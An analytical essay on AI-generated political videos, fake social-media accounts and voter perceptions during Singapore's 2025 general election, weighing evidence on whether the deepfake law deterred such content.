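The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025) reports a count that the broadcaster CNA (Channel NewsAsia) published on 21 April 2025. CNA found 73 election-related AI videos posted between 15 and 19 April, all on TikTok, compared with 64 between 14 March and 14 April. The rate rose from two a day to almost 15.

Only 11 of the 73 contained generated or manipulated visuals of prospective candidates, and so potentially broke the law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong appeared in seven of the 11. Another 16 videos combined genuine footage of prospective candidates with AI elements such as a synthetic narrator, bringing the total to 27. Those 16 were probably legal, because a narrator talking over real footage does not make a candidate appear to say something they didn't. Some of the 73 were plainly jokes that dressed politicians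 in football kit, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume.

The most widely circulated video had more than 70,000 plays. It showed an AI portrait of Wong while a synthetic voice spoke in Thai, and its caption correctly stated that parliament had been dissolved. It was probably made for Thai speakers, few of whom could vote in Singapore. The OECD's *Surge in AI-generated Political Videos Ahead of Singapore Elections* (2025) classed the episode as a hazard rather than an incident because CNA had reported no actual harm.

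CNA's count ended four days before Nomination Day, so it excludes the nine days of campaigning. It also includes only what reporters could find in public.

### Fake accounts, with and without AI

Fake accounts attracted as much attention as fake videos, but the evidence that they used AI is limited. The Straits Times found at least 20 accounts on Facebook and Instagram that attacked various parties, often with false claims. According to Marketing-Interactive, many used AI-generated images to pass as Singaporeans. Mothership's *Authorities investigating social media accounts targeting political parties during GE2025* (2025) also mentions the AI images, but says the accounts appeared shortly before Nomination Day, while Marketing-Interactive says they appeared shortly after.

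CNA investigated much larger networks in three reports. International IDEA summarises the first two, and CNA's *GE2025* (2025) is the third.

| Report | Suspected fake accounts | Activity | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times, April | At least 20 | Negative, often false posts about candidates | AI-generated images on many accounts |
| CNA, 24 April | 149 | 409 suspicious posts and comments | None in International IDEA's summary |
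| CNA, 29 April | More than 900 | More than 5,000 comments in a day | None in International IDEA's summary |
| CNA, 1 May | 1,631 | 7,917 comments over two days | None reported |

The same accounts may appear in more than one report, so the figures should not be added together. For the third report, CNA examined 16,811 comments under 37 Facebook news posts about two candidates of the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) and an abandoned insurance deal. It judged 47% of the comments inauthentic. Some of the accounts behind them stirred up anger at the PAP, while others stirred up fear of the opposition. They relied on copied comments, including an attack on a PAP candidate that appeared 48 times.

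Pasting the same sentence 48 times does not require AI, and a language model could have worded each comment differently. The repetition also helped expose the accounts. Reporters who look for duplicated text and bursts of posting will catch crude networks more easily than networks that use AI well, so the lack of evidence of AI use is only weak evidence that nobody used it.

Meta, which owns Facebook, disputed the scale, telling CNA during its investigation that it did not see widespread inauthentic activity. In September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament in a written answer that it had not requested any removals over inauthentic accounts, but had worked with Meta, which acted against accounts that broke its rules (MDDI, 2025). The government did order Meta to block several posts on 25 April, but on the ground that they were election advertising published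 by foreigners (MHA, 2025).

### What voters noticed

Soon and her colleagues surveyed 2,071 citizens online between 5 and 20 May 2025, just after the vote. When asked how often they had come across AI-manipulated content during the election, 64.3% of respondents said rarely or never, and 35.8% said sometimes or more often.

Respondents were more likely to worry about AI than to notice it. About 65% were concerned about large-scale disinformation campaigns, and 64.3% agreed that deepfakes made it hard to trust what was true online. Without an earlier survey for comparison, the results cannot show how much of that distrust came from the election. More respondents were confident that the government could protect elections from AI risks (70.2%) than that technology companies could (57.9%). The published results do not cover what people did when they came across AI content, such as whether they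 checked, shared or reported it.

Respondents could report only the fakes they recognised. Just over half (53.4%) were confident they could spot AI-manipulated content, but Soon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's confidence substantially exceeded their accuracy on 13 of 16 videos.

The survey result is compatible with very different levels of exposure to AI content. Suppose that 60% of voters came across AI content, half of them recognised it, and 10% of the voters who saw none mistook something genuine for AI. Then 34% would report an encounter. The figure would also be 34% if only 30% of voters came across AI content but 90% of them recognised it, with the same rate of false alarms.

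The sample could also have affected the results. Only 15.8% of respondents said they had voted for the opposition, which won about 34% of valid votes. Some opposition voters may have declined to say so. But if the survey reached too few of them, it may understate encounters, because the opposition voters it did reach used newer media more than PAP voters did.

### Did the law keep deepfakes away?

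At the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025, Teo said that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes or large-scale coordinated misinformation during the election, according to Marketing-Interactive's paraphrase. The public evidence is broadly consistent with her view of deepfakes, but her view of coordinated misinformation is harder to reconcile with CNA's findings, unless Meta was right about the scale.

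It is unclear whether ELIONA kept the election quiet. The law may have deterred people, which would fit with the joke costumes, since obvious fakes are legal. But Indian creators had no such law and still made their fakes obvious, because they feared defamation suits and lost work. Demand for deepfakes may have been low, since the PAP won 87 of 97 seats and anyone who wanted to sway a comment section could do it by copying and pasting. Malicious fakes may also have circulated in private chats, where neither reporters nor officials would have seen them.

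CNA's count could have helped to separate these explanations, because the ban began on 15 April, the first day of the count's busier period. A fall from that day in the share of AI videos with manipulated visuals of likely candidates would have been some evidence of deterrence, but The Week gives that share only for the later videos.

AI videos about Singapore became much more common after the election. CNA found hundreds of Chinese-language ones on YouTube, and seven in ten attacked Wong, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*. YouTube terminated the channels CNA had flagged, Malay Mail (2026) reported. CNA also found at least 30 TikTok accounts that posted more than 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026, almost all AI-made or altered, according to Thairath.

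ELIONA did not apply to these videos because no election was under way. Their timing is weak evidence that the law had held such material back, since video tools also improved over those months and anonymous operators abroad would have had little reason to fear a Singaporean fine. The videos do make it less likely that the election was quiet for lack of interest in making AI propaganda about Singapore.
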